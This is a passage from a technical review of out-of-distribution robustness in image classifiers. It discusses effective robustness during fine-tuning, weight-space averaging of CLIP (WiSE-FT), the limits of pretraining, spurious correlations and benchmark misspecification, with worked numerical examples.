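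Peaks were also generally higher after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet, and higher still after JFT. The smallest BiT design was an exception, with its highest peak after pretraining on ImageNet alone. This comparison also can't separate the effect of a dataset's diversity from that of its size. In a more controlled comparison, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and those that then trained on ImageNet before moving to CIFAR-10 had a peak about 1 point lower than the others. Training on a narrower dataset in between can apparently undo part of the benefit of a broad one.

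The choice of fine-tuning data also affects ρ. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 hardest, the 5,000 easiest or 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The hardest images gave the highest ρ, even without pretraining, but lower ID accuracy than random images. One possible reason for the higher ρ is that CIFAR-10.1, the OOD test set, contains more hard images than CIFAR-10, so training on hard images makes the training data more similar to the test data.

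### When a lower ρ comes with better accuracy

A high ρ in the middle of fine-tuning doesn't mean that training should stop there. The two CLIP models that the paper plots beside its own networks show why. Its trend for ImageNetV2 is

logit(OOD) = 0.9225 · logit(ID) − 0.4896

which gives the following values:

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted by the trend (%) | ρ (points) |
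|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 5.9 |
| With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 0.1 |

The trained classifier has lost nearly all of the ρ but is 5.8 points more accurate on ImageNetV2. That 5.8-point gain is its τ, which combines an accuracy gain of 11.6 points with a robustness loss of 5.8 points. The trained classifier is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects images like those in ImageNetV2. The same choice arises partway through training a BiT network, because its OOD accuracy is still rising when its ρ begins to fall.

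Part of the rise and fall also comes from the shape of the trend, which is furthest from the diagonal at middling accuracies and so leaves the most room for a large ρ there. Suppose a model always closed half of the distance between the trend and the diagonal:

| ID accuracy (%) | Distance from the trend to the diagonal (points) | ρ if the model closes half of it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
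| 40 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| 65 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 85 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 95 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

If a model always covered the same share of the distance from the trend to the diagonal, its ρ would still peak and decline. Andreassen and colleagues noticed this and also plotted ρ as a share of that distance. For the BiT networks, the share mostly fell throughout fine-tuning, without the same peak. The loss of robustness is therefore real, but the peak is partly due to how ρ is measured. For CLIP, the share falls from 49% to about 1%. If it had stayed at 49%, ρ would still have dropped from 5.9 to 4.7, because the distance is smaller at 85.4% accuracy. The shape of the trend thus explains about a fifth of the actual drop in ρ.

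### Different mistakes, and remedies that failed

Models at their peak ρ make different mistakes from ordinary models. Every testbed model misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. The largest JFT network, stopped at its highest ρ, correctly classified 10% of these (237 images across 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 images and found no pattern.

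This agrees with Mania and Sra's explanation that models fall on a line because stronger models are right on nearly every image that weaker ones get right. The JFT network departed from this pattern at its peak and followed it much more closely after full fine-tuning. But making different mistakes isn't enough for a high ρ. CLIP with a trained classifier had a ρ of nearly zero, even though it still differed from ordinary models more than the fully fine-tuned JFT network did.

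Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep ρ high until the end:

- **Replaying old images.** A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet normally fell from 69% to 39% on ImageNet during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept it at 63%, but ρ on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher.
- **Keeping the old output layer.** They matched CIFAR-10's classes to ImageNet's so that the network could start from its pretrained output layer. This made no significant difference, with or without replayed images.
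- **Penalising changes to the weights.** A weak penalty didn't raise ρ, and a strong one kept ID accuracy low.
- **Moving to harder images.** Gradually removing the easy images had no effect. Switching a finished model to hard images raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy.

The replay result is the most surprising. Retaining performance on the pretraining task was evidently not enough to preserve ρ, although forgetting that task had seemed a natural explanation for the loss.

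### Averaging the model before and after fine-tuning

A simpler method worked better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ that of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α is the mixing weight, between 0 and 1. They named the method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original.

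If only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. This is not true when the whole network has changed, and averaging the weights then usually fails. For example, averaging two networks trained from different random weights gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and apparently ends in a region that can be reached from θ₀ along a straight line without a large drop in accuracy. Why the models along that line do so well on shifted data remains unexplained.

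The table shows the results for the largest CLIP model, with all layers of the image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet (in %):

| Test set | Zero-shot (α = 0) | Averaged (α = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
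| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 but lowered it on the other four shifts, including a 12.3-point drop on ImageNet-A. On those four test sets, the fine-tuned model gives fewer correct answers in addition to having a lower ρ.

As α rises from 0, the averaged model's point moves right and up. At α = 0.5, it is above and to the right of both original models. It then drops steeply towards the fine-tuned model, with little change in ID accuracy. The α = 0.5 model is 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points more accurate on average across the shifts. Wortsman and colleagues also report results for the best α on each test set, but choosing α that way uses the test labels and improves on α = 0.5 by at most 1.1 points.

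Mixing two models' answers at random can also produce a positive ρ, because the trend is curved on linear axes. Choosing between the two models' answers with equal probability would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts. The averaged model exceeds both accuracies by more than 5 percentage points, so random mixing does not explain its ρ.

On the ImageNetV2 trend above, ρ is 5.8 for the zero-shot model, 1.8 for the averaged model and −0.1 for the fine-tuned one. On this test set, averaging recovers about a third of the ρ lost in fine-tuning. The zero-shot model would still rank first by ρ, although the averaged model is more accurate on ImageNet and on all five shifts.

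The method also worked on other datasets. With α = 0.5, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on the FMoW satellite images, 6.2 on the iWildCam wildlife images, 1.7 on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on CIFAR-10.2, 9.0 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 23.2 on YTBB-Robust, and lost at most 0.3 points of ID accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP had scored below 30% on FMoW and iWildCam, so even a poor zero-shot model can be useful in the average. The method needs a model that can already attempt the task, but that model doesn't have to be trained on captions. For a vision transformer trained on JFT, whose classes the researchers matched to ImageNet's by hand, α = 0.8 raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points.

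Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes at two learning rates. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who chose between these runs by ID accuracy alone would be almost guessing about their OOD accuracy. No ordinary fine-tuning setting they tried matched the best averaged models. The only other method that matched them was a running average of the weights during training.

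When fine-tuning trained only a new linear classifier, the gain came from averaging two models that tended to be right on different images. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models were each more confident on the data where they were more accurate. When they disagreed, the average therefore usually followed the zero-shot model on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. The exception among the shifts was ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

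### Which failures pretraining can repair

Averaging preserves what a model learned in pretraining, but pretraining doesn't help with every shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNet-Sketch. None had a ρ above 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

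They explain the difference with the theory of logistic regression that Jordan applied to random seeds. If W contains all the directions in which the training examples vary, gradient descent from the initial weights w_init ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

The training data alone determine w*. Pretraining changes w_init, so it can only affect how the model treats examples that vary in directions the training data do not.

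For example, suppose each image has two features, shape and tint, and every training image has a tint of 0. Training gives shape a weight of 2 and leaves the weight of tint at its starting value. If that value is 1.5, a new image with shape 1 and tint −2 scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the model gives the wrong answer. If pretraining had already lowered the weight of tint to 0.1, the score would be 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the answer would be right. The two models give identical scores on images with a tint of 0.

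Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. An out-of-support shift contains inputs that could not plausibly have come from the training source, such as night photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. An in-support shift only changes how often familiar inputs occur. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to tell them apart by the background, and it will fail when the proportions are reversed. According to this theory, pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones.

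They tested this by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts were in-support, and either changed the class frequencies or removed a link between class and tint present in training. The other two were out-of-support, and either added unfamiliar tints or turned the images upside down. Fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer had almost no effective robustness (ρ) on the in-support shifts, but substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support ones. The baseline was weaker than usual because it consisted of one network at different stages of training.

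For natural shifts, they trained a classifier to separate test images that looked like ImageNet from those that didn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher ρ on the images that didn't look like ImageNet than on the ones that did. On ImageNetV2, ρ was small for both groups, perhaps because even the images classified as unlike ImageNet are close to it and are just harder.

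This may explain what puzzled Andreassen and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the ImageNet training data largely determine how a model treats images like those in ImageNetV2, so ρ disappears there. The pretrained weights can matter more for renditions and unusual scenes. The theory doesn't explain why full fine-tuning made CLIP worse on ImageNet-R, because in logistic regression fine-tuning doesn't change the perpendicular weights. In a deep network, changing the early layers also changes how the network represents unfamiliar images. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* found that full fine-tuning can do worse on OOD data than training only the last layer if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. CLIP follows this pattern, averaging 72.6% on the five shifts when Wortsman and colleagues trained only the classifier and 68.6% when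 they trained the whole model.

Since pretraining doesn't remove biases in the fine-tuning data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined it with methods that do. In the FMoW satellite dataset, the test images come from later years, and some regions are rare in the training data. Pretraining gave some ρ, as did retraining the last layer on regionally balanced data, and combining the two gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images.

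Their most striking example uses CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to use gender as a cue fails on blond men, so they plotted accuracy on the worst of the four groups of hair colour and gender against overall accuracy. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had almost no ρ. When they fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images of women, with each photograph paired with a copy edited to have the opposite hair colour, it had both high accuracy and high ρ. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also had high ρ, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

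### Fine-tuning since 2024

Larger pretraining sets haven't removed the problem. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on large datasets lost much of what they had learned when fine-tuned on a new task. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses the severe loss of OOD and zero-shot accuracy that still follows ordinary fine-tuning. Its method is meant to preserve the geometric arrangement of the embeddings during fine-tuning.

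The choice of fine-tuning method may matter less for natural shifts than for adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods on six datasets and found that robustness to attacks traded off against accuracy, while robustness on out-of-distribution data closely followed accuracy. One would expect the second result if all seven methods mostly moved models along a common trend.

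Much of the work from 2026 fine-tunes CLIP to resist adversarial attacks and tests natural shifts only secondarily. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that keeping CLIP's contrastive loss during adversarial fine-tuning improves robustness across datasets and shifts. *AGFT* (2026) compares its method with TGA-ZSR after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. TGA-ZSR was more accurate on ImageNet, but AGFT was more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Because AGFT has lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy, it must have the higher ρ on any rising trend, and in this case the higher ρ comes with more correct answers under shift.

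Such training can also make a model too specialized to ImageNet. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) progressively replaced CLIP's layers with those of adversarially fine-tuned versions. Accuracy and resistance to attacks on pictures of flowers, food and cars both fell as the replacement reached the middle and deep layers, so the paper recommends changing only the early layers. Classifying those pictures is a new task rather than a shifted version of ImageNet, so the results measure how well the model transfers, not its ρ. In the audit by Jia and colleagues, which also covered image segmentation and questions about images, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most tests.

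*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. As fine-tuning continues, a model's first attempt is more often right, but its answers become less varied. The averaged model had both accurate first attempts and varied answers, and reinforcement learning that started from it reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. These tests measure the variety of a model's solutions rather than its accuracy under a distribution shift, so they don't show that averaging makes language models more robust.

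## Datasets where better in-distribution accuracy goes with worse accuracy elsewhere

Wenzel and colleagues saw no trend of out-of-distribution accuracy falling as in-distribution accuracy rose in any of their dataset pairs, but other researchers have since found such trends, mostly on data with spurious features. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift, like the indoor backgrounds of the cat photographs in the previous section.

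*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model could therefore miss patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the test data. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers typically call a correlation spurious if it does not hold at test time. An indoor background is a good cue for cats if most cats in the test photographs are indoors too.

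### A two-feature example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and each image has two features. Shape equals y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, on both ID and OOD data. Background equals y plus the same amount of noise on ID data, but −0.5y plus noise on OOD data, so it now points the wrong way. A classifier computes shape + w · background and answers according to the sign. Its accuracies are

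ID accuracy = Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

OOD accuracy = Φ((1 − 0.5w) / √(1 + w²))

The last column of the table shows a milder shift, in which background equals +0.5y plus noise and is therefore weaker but still helpful.

| Weight on background (w) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy, cue reversed (%) | OOD accuracy, cue weakened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.25 | 88.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
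| 0.5 | 91.0 | 74.9 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 63.8 | 85.6 |

Training for ID accuracy leads to w = 1, which gives the highest possible accuracy on ID data but the lowest accuracy of any w in the table when the cue reverses. Under the milder shift, this classifier is still more accurate than one that ignores the background.

A falling trend also makes ρ hard to interpret, because ρ depends on which models set the baseline. If the four classifiers in the table set it for the reversed cue, the classifier with w = 0 lies on the baseline and has a ρ of 0. If instead the baseline models all have w = 1 and differ only in how much irrelevant noise they pick up from other features, that noise divides each model's two probits by the same number, so the models form a rising line with a slope of 0.25. At 84.1% ID accuracy, this line predicts 59.9% OOD accuracy, which gives the classifier with w = 0 a ρ of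 24 points.

Researchers often study such reversals on coloured MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits in red or green. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes colour and label as strongly correlated, with the correlation flipped between the training and test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the two domains where colour had its usual correlation with the label, but failed in the one where the correlation was reversed. Adding another reversed domain made the difference between typical and worst-case accuracy much smaller, while adding one with the usual correlation left it large.

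In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show that a model can rely on the cue even when the real feature is easy to learn. They analysed linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks and found two separate reasons for this, one geometric and one statistical. Both come from the way the correlation skews the training data.

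### Deliberately diverse models on Camelyon17

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises on the Camelyon17 tumour images, a dataset where changing only the random seed produces very different OOD accuracies. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each from scratch. Using ten new seeds per network and one to ten passes through the data, they produced 1,000 ordinary models.

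They then repeated the retraining with a method that forces models to differ. It trains 24 copies of the last layer side by side and minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ · diversity loss

The diversity loss adds up the dot products between the gradients of every pair of copies on every training image. A copy's gradient shows which features its answer is most sensitive to, so two copies that respond to the same features have a large dot product. A high λ (10 here) therefore pushes the copies towards different features. Training with this loss produced about 24,000 more models.

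For almost all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy already tended to fall slightly as ID accuracy rose among the ordinary models, mainly because accuracy differed between models trained for longer and those trained briefly. This trend was easy to miss because the models' ID accuracies covered such a narrow range. The diverse models covered a much wider range, and in the clearest plots OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. This pattern was less clear for some networks.

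All of these models are linear classifiers on frozen features, and most exist only because a special loss made them differ from one another. They are evidence that a DenseNet can have weights that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, but not of how often ordinary training finds such weights. The trade-off also isn't a fixed property of the dataset. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on the Camelyon17 leaderboard, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment.

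Their theory describes the same conflict as the two-feature example, but for linear regression. The spurious features equal the label plus noise, and only the amount of noise changes between ID and OOD data. If it changes enough, adding one more spurious feature to a model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error. A cue can therefore do harm without reversing, if it becomes so noisy that the weight a model learned for it is much too large.

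### How the choice of models can hide a falling trend

Teney and colleagues redrew their plot to show why earlier studies had missed the pattern. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one panel. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical column like those in the study by Wenzel and colleagues.

Two ordinary choices caused this. Stopping every model at the same point in training removed the differences between short and long training. Pooling the networks hid the smaller trend within each group, because the groups had very different average OOD accuracies. Teney and colleagues also argue that testing many architectures is a poor substitute for real variety, since convolutional networks and vision transformers can fail in similar ways.

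Selecting models by ID accuracy narrows the range further. The paper introducing Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious cues, tuned every method for ID accuracy. All of them reached 98% to 99%, and the paper reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues reply that the tuning discarded every model that could have revealed a correlation.

They also tested five other datasets, this time with standard architectures and common training methods. On four of them, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, to varying degrees. The pattern was clearest on waterbirds, which pairs pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, and WildTime-arXiv, a collection of research papers whose content changes over the years. In each training run, they marked the epoch (pass through the data) with the highest ID accuracy and the one with the highest OOD accuracy, and they describe a clear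 trade-off between the two accuracies.

Part of that trade-off is guaranteed by how the two epochs are chosen. The epoch with the best ID accuracy can't have lower ID accuracy than the epoch with the best OOD accuracy, and it can't have higher OOD accuracy, so the same pattern would appear even if the two accuracies fluctuated independently. The wide range of both accuracies across epochs, seeds and methods is stronger evidence of a trade-off.

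Teney and colleagues collected further cases from the literature, including plots by Ramé and colleagues in which OOD accuracy rises and then falls. Another of their cases, the BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, is less convincing because the runs form a vertical column, which doesn't show whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with in-distribution accuracy.

They claim that you can't know in advance whether a new task has a falling trend. They don't claim that such trends are common, and they say that their frequency is hard to estimate. If a task does have one, choosing models with higher ID accuracy improves OOD accuracy up to a peak and lowers it after that. They also wouldn't expect more training data alone to solve the problem, because a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

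### When models memorise wrong labels

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned a rising trend between ID and OOD accuracy into a falling one by corrupting the training labels. They began with coloured MNIST, where they trained a small network to decide whether a digit was below 5. The digit's colour partly predicted the answer, and training continued until the network made no errors on the training data. The OOD test had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

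They then fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet networks on FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite images with an artificial link between region and label. They used five architectures and varied the learning rate, weight decay and width. For the noisy version, they corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Did the network fit every training label? | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
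| Noisy | Yes | Falling |
| Noisy | No | Rising, but weaker than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row used early stopping, stronger regularisation or fewer parameters. Early stopping is therefore one of several ways to keep the trend positive. The clean networks had the same spurious link between region and label, so that link alone wasn't enough to reverse the trend. Experiments in the paper's appendix suggest that the link was necessary for the reversal on these datasets.

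This happens because the network can't fit a wrong label using real features. It has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but happen to distinguish that training example from the others. This does little harm on ID data, but it makes the network's answers depend on many more features that a distribution shift can change.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that a few signal features determine the true label and that the shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier uses k of these. The theorem has three conditions:

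- **Sensitivity.** Each of the k nuisance features has a weight of at least m and at most M in absolute value.
- **Alignment.** On average, the shift pushes against the weights. If wᵢ is the weight of nuisance feature i and νᵢ is the average change in it, then −Σ wᵢνᵢ / Σ |wᵢ| is at least γ, where γ is positive.
- **Small margins.** Among the examples that the classifier labels positive, the highest score C is no larger than mγk.

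The probability that the shift flips a positive answer is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

Γ = k · (mγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

where σ measures how much the shift varies from example to example.

For example, suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with an absolute weight of 0.1, and let γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. The shift lowers a score by 100 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 5 points on average, so even the highest score of 2 typically falls to about −3. Γ is 4.5, and the shift flips at least 98.9% of positive answers. With only 50 nuisance features, Γ is 0.25 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 22%. A second result relaxes the last two conditions by allowing some examples to have large margins and allowing a mixture of shifts that push in opposite directions.

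In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy. It also raised OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but lowered it when they were noisy, because the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise the additional wrong labels.

The alignment condition explains how a falling trend can coexist with the straight lines in *Accuracy on the Line*. The random shifts in Miller and colleagues' theory are almost perpendicular to a classifier's weights, so γ is close to zero. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact perpendicularity is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough for their theorem. In their simulation, however, the trend was negative only when the shift was within 45° of pointing directly against the weights. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is usually within 7° of perpendicular.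 A falling trend therefore needs a shift that specifically counteracts what the model has learned, such as the reversal of a spurious cue.

The satellite experiment used far more label noise than most curated datasets contain, and it is unclear how large the effect would be if only a few per cent of labels were wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* studied whether training methods that resist label noise also do better on new domains. In theory, these methods should rely less on spurious cues, but experiments on synthetic and real data gave no clear evidence of a general benefit.

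### A curved trend between majority and minority groups

In a subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) plotted accuracy on the majority group against accuracy on the minority group and found a curve they called a "moon shape". The curve appeared across architectures, training settings, training lengths and degrees of imbalance between the groups. In controlled experiments, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced.

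A variant of the two-feature example shows how such a curve can arise. Let the background match the label for the majority and contradict it for the minority, and let shape be twice as informative as background but slower to learn. Fix the weight on the background at 1 and let the weight on shape grow:

| Weight on shape | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 15.9 |
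| 0.5 | 96.3 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 91.0 |

An untrained model starts at 50% on both groups. It moves right and down as it learns the background, then steeply up as it learns the shape. Teney and colleagues similarly describe a turning point in the results of Liang and colleagues, between models with a negative correlation and models with a positive one.

Probit scaling doesn't straighten this curve. On probit axes, a line through the first and last rows predicts 69% minority accuracy for the second model. That would give the model a ρ of −19 points, even though it is only at an earlier stage of the same path. Reading ρ from a plot of subgroups therefore requires checking first that the baseline has the right shape.

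### Can a benchmark with a rising line detect spurious features?

Many domain generalization methods try to remove spurious features so that models work on data from unseen sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared these methods on DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that DomainBed and WILDS are still the standard points of reference.

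The special methods for domain generalization may not work, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the tests can't show whether they do. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data also does best on the OOD data. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that ID and OOD accuracy don't form a strong rising line when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked do have such a line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether the methods work.

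The last column of the first table in this section illustrates this. The cue is weaker on the OOD data but still helpful, so the classifier that relies on it fully scores 85.6%, while the one that ignores it scores 84.1%. A method that removed the cue completely would look slightly harmful here, but it would gain 20 points on the data where the cue is reversed.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise with in-distribution accuracy, and lists the few existing datasets that qualify. For new benchmarks, it suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how a cue relates to the label. Stanford HAI, drawing on the same research, also warns against averaging results over datasets and against choosing models using data unlike the data they will face.

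Many practical shifts do produce rising lines. Miller and colleagues found them on satellite images, wildlife photographs and reproduced test sets, none of which they had built to show that pattern. If the data a model will face resemble these, in-distribution accuracy is a good guide, and giving up useful cues for safety is a poor choice. Stanford HAI describes such cases as an ideal setting for ordinary training, so the disagreement is mainly about which shifts a benchmark should represent. A hospital worried about chest tubes can't take reassurance from a dataset on which cues remain helpful, however realistic it is.

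A rising line can indicate a misspecified test only if the plotted models differ in how much they use the cue. In the two-feature example with the reversed cue, models that all had w = 1 formed a perfect rising line, yet the test could still detect reliance on the background, because the classifier with w = 0 was 24 points above that line. Teney and colleagues made this criticism of earlier studies, and it applies here in the other direction. Training a few models on data with the suspected cue removed would show more directly than the line's slope whether the test is misspecified.

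Too few distinct images or large random variation between training runs can also scatter the points, so the lack of a linear trend doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

### Subsets with the opposite trend

A rising line could also be an average over groups of images with different trends. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. OODSelect then looks for the subset of a given size S on which probit-scaled ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation. Checking every subset is impossible, so it gives each example a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to minimise

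correlation(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the chosen examples) + λ · (S − Σ sᵢ)²

The second term keeps the subset near the intended size. The models that chose the subset and the models that tested it were different.

The next table lists the largest subsets for which they report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, with the shares recalculated from the counts:

| OOD data | Examples | Largest subset with a negative trend | Share |
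|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
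| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for all the images and −0.60 for the chosen 55,000. It stayed positive for random subsets. Rank correlations were similar, so the results weren't due to a few extreme models. When the models used to choose the images and the models tested on them came from different architecture families, the strength of the negative correlation changed, but it was still negative.

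These checks establish that the subsets exist and that new models behave the same way on them. The size of a subset is harder to interpret, because a correlation shows how consistently accuracy falls, and not by how much. An invented set of 1,000 images illustrates the problem. Assume that accuracy changes evenly from the weakest model to the best:

| Images | Number | Accuracy of the weakest model (%) | Accuracy of the best model (%) |
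|---|---|---|---|
| Better models do better | 250 | 50 | 90 |
| All models do equally well | 650 | 85 | 85 |
| Better models do worse | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| All images | 1,000 | 73.8 | 80.8 |
| Without the first group | 750 | 81.7 | 77.7 |

Removing the 25% of images on which better models do better leaves a subset with a perfectly negative trend, although better models do worse on only 10% of all the images. The other 65% don't affect the trend's direction. Including such neutral images helps OODSelect fill a subset of fixed size without restoring the positive trend.

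The MIT EECS article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That can be true of average accuracy over the selected patients even if most of them would get the same diagnosis from a model that did worse at the first hospital. The number of patients whom the first hospital's best models fail could be much smaller.

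Wrong labels in the test set could also produce the negative trends, so spurious features may not be the cause. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked for this on the images misclassified most often and found a correlation close to zero. That check is weak because images that every model gets wrong show no trend and can hide the trend on the mislabelled ones.

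Another experiment in the paper is better evidence that wrong labels don't explain the negative trend. Zero-shot image-text models showed positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the subsets consisted mainly of mislabelled images, better image-text models should also have done worse on them. The negative trend therefore seems to depend on what models learn from the ID training data, as expected if they learn a spurious cue. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the image-text models are robust, since both test sets may be unlike the models' training data, or both may have been included in it.

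Their claim that the subsets are meaningful groups is better supported for Terra Incognita than for the chest X-rays. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out show bobcats in the centre of the picture by daylight, which suggests a plausible cue. On the chest X-rays, the clearest clinical difference they report is small, with a "Pleural Other" prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. The share of patients with no finding was nearly the same (39% and 38%), so the subset isn't simply one of the two classes.

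The conclusion has also become more cautious. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, while the version that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS says it "can be" one. "Artifact" is still a strong word, because the average correctly predicts which model will make fewer mistakes on the whole test set. It misleads only readers who need to know how a model performs on a particular group.

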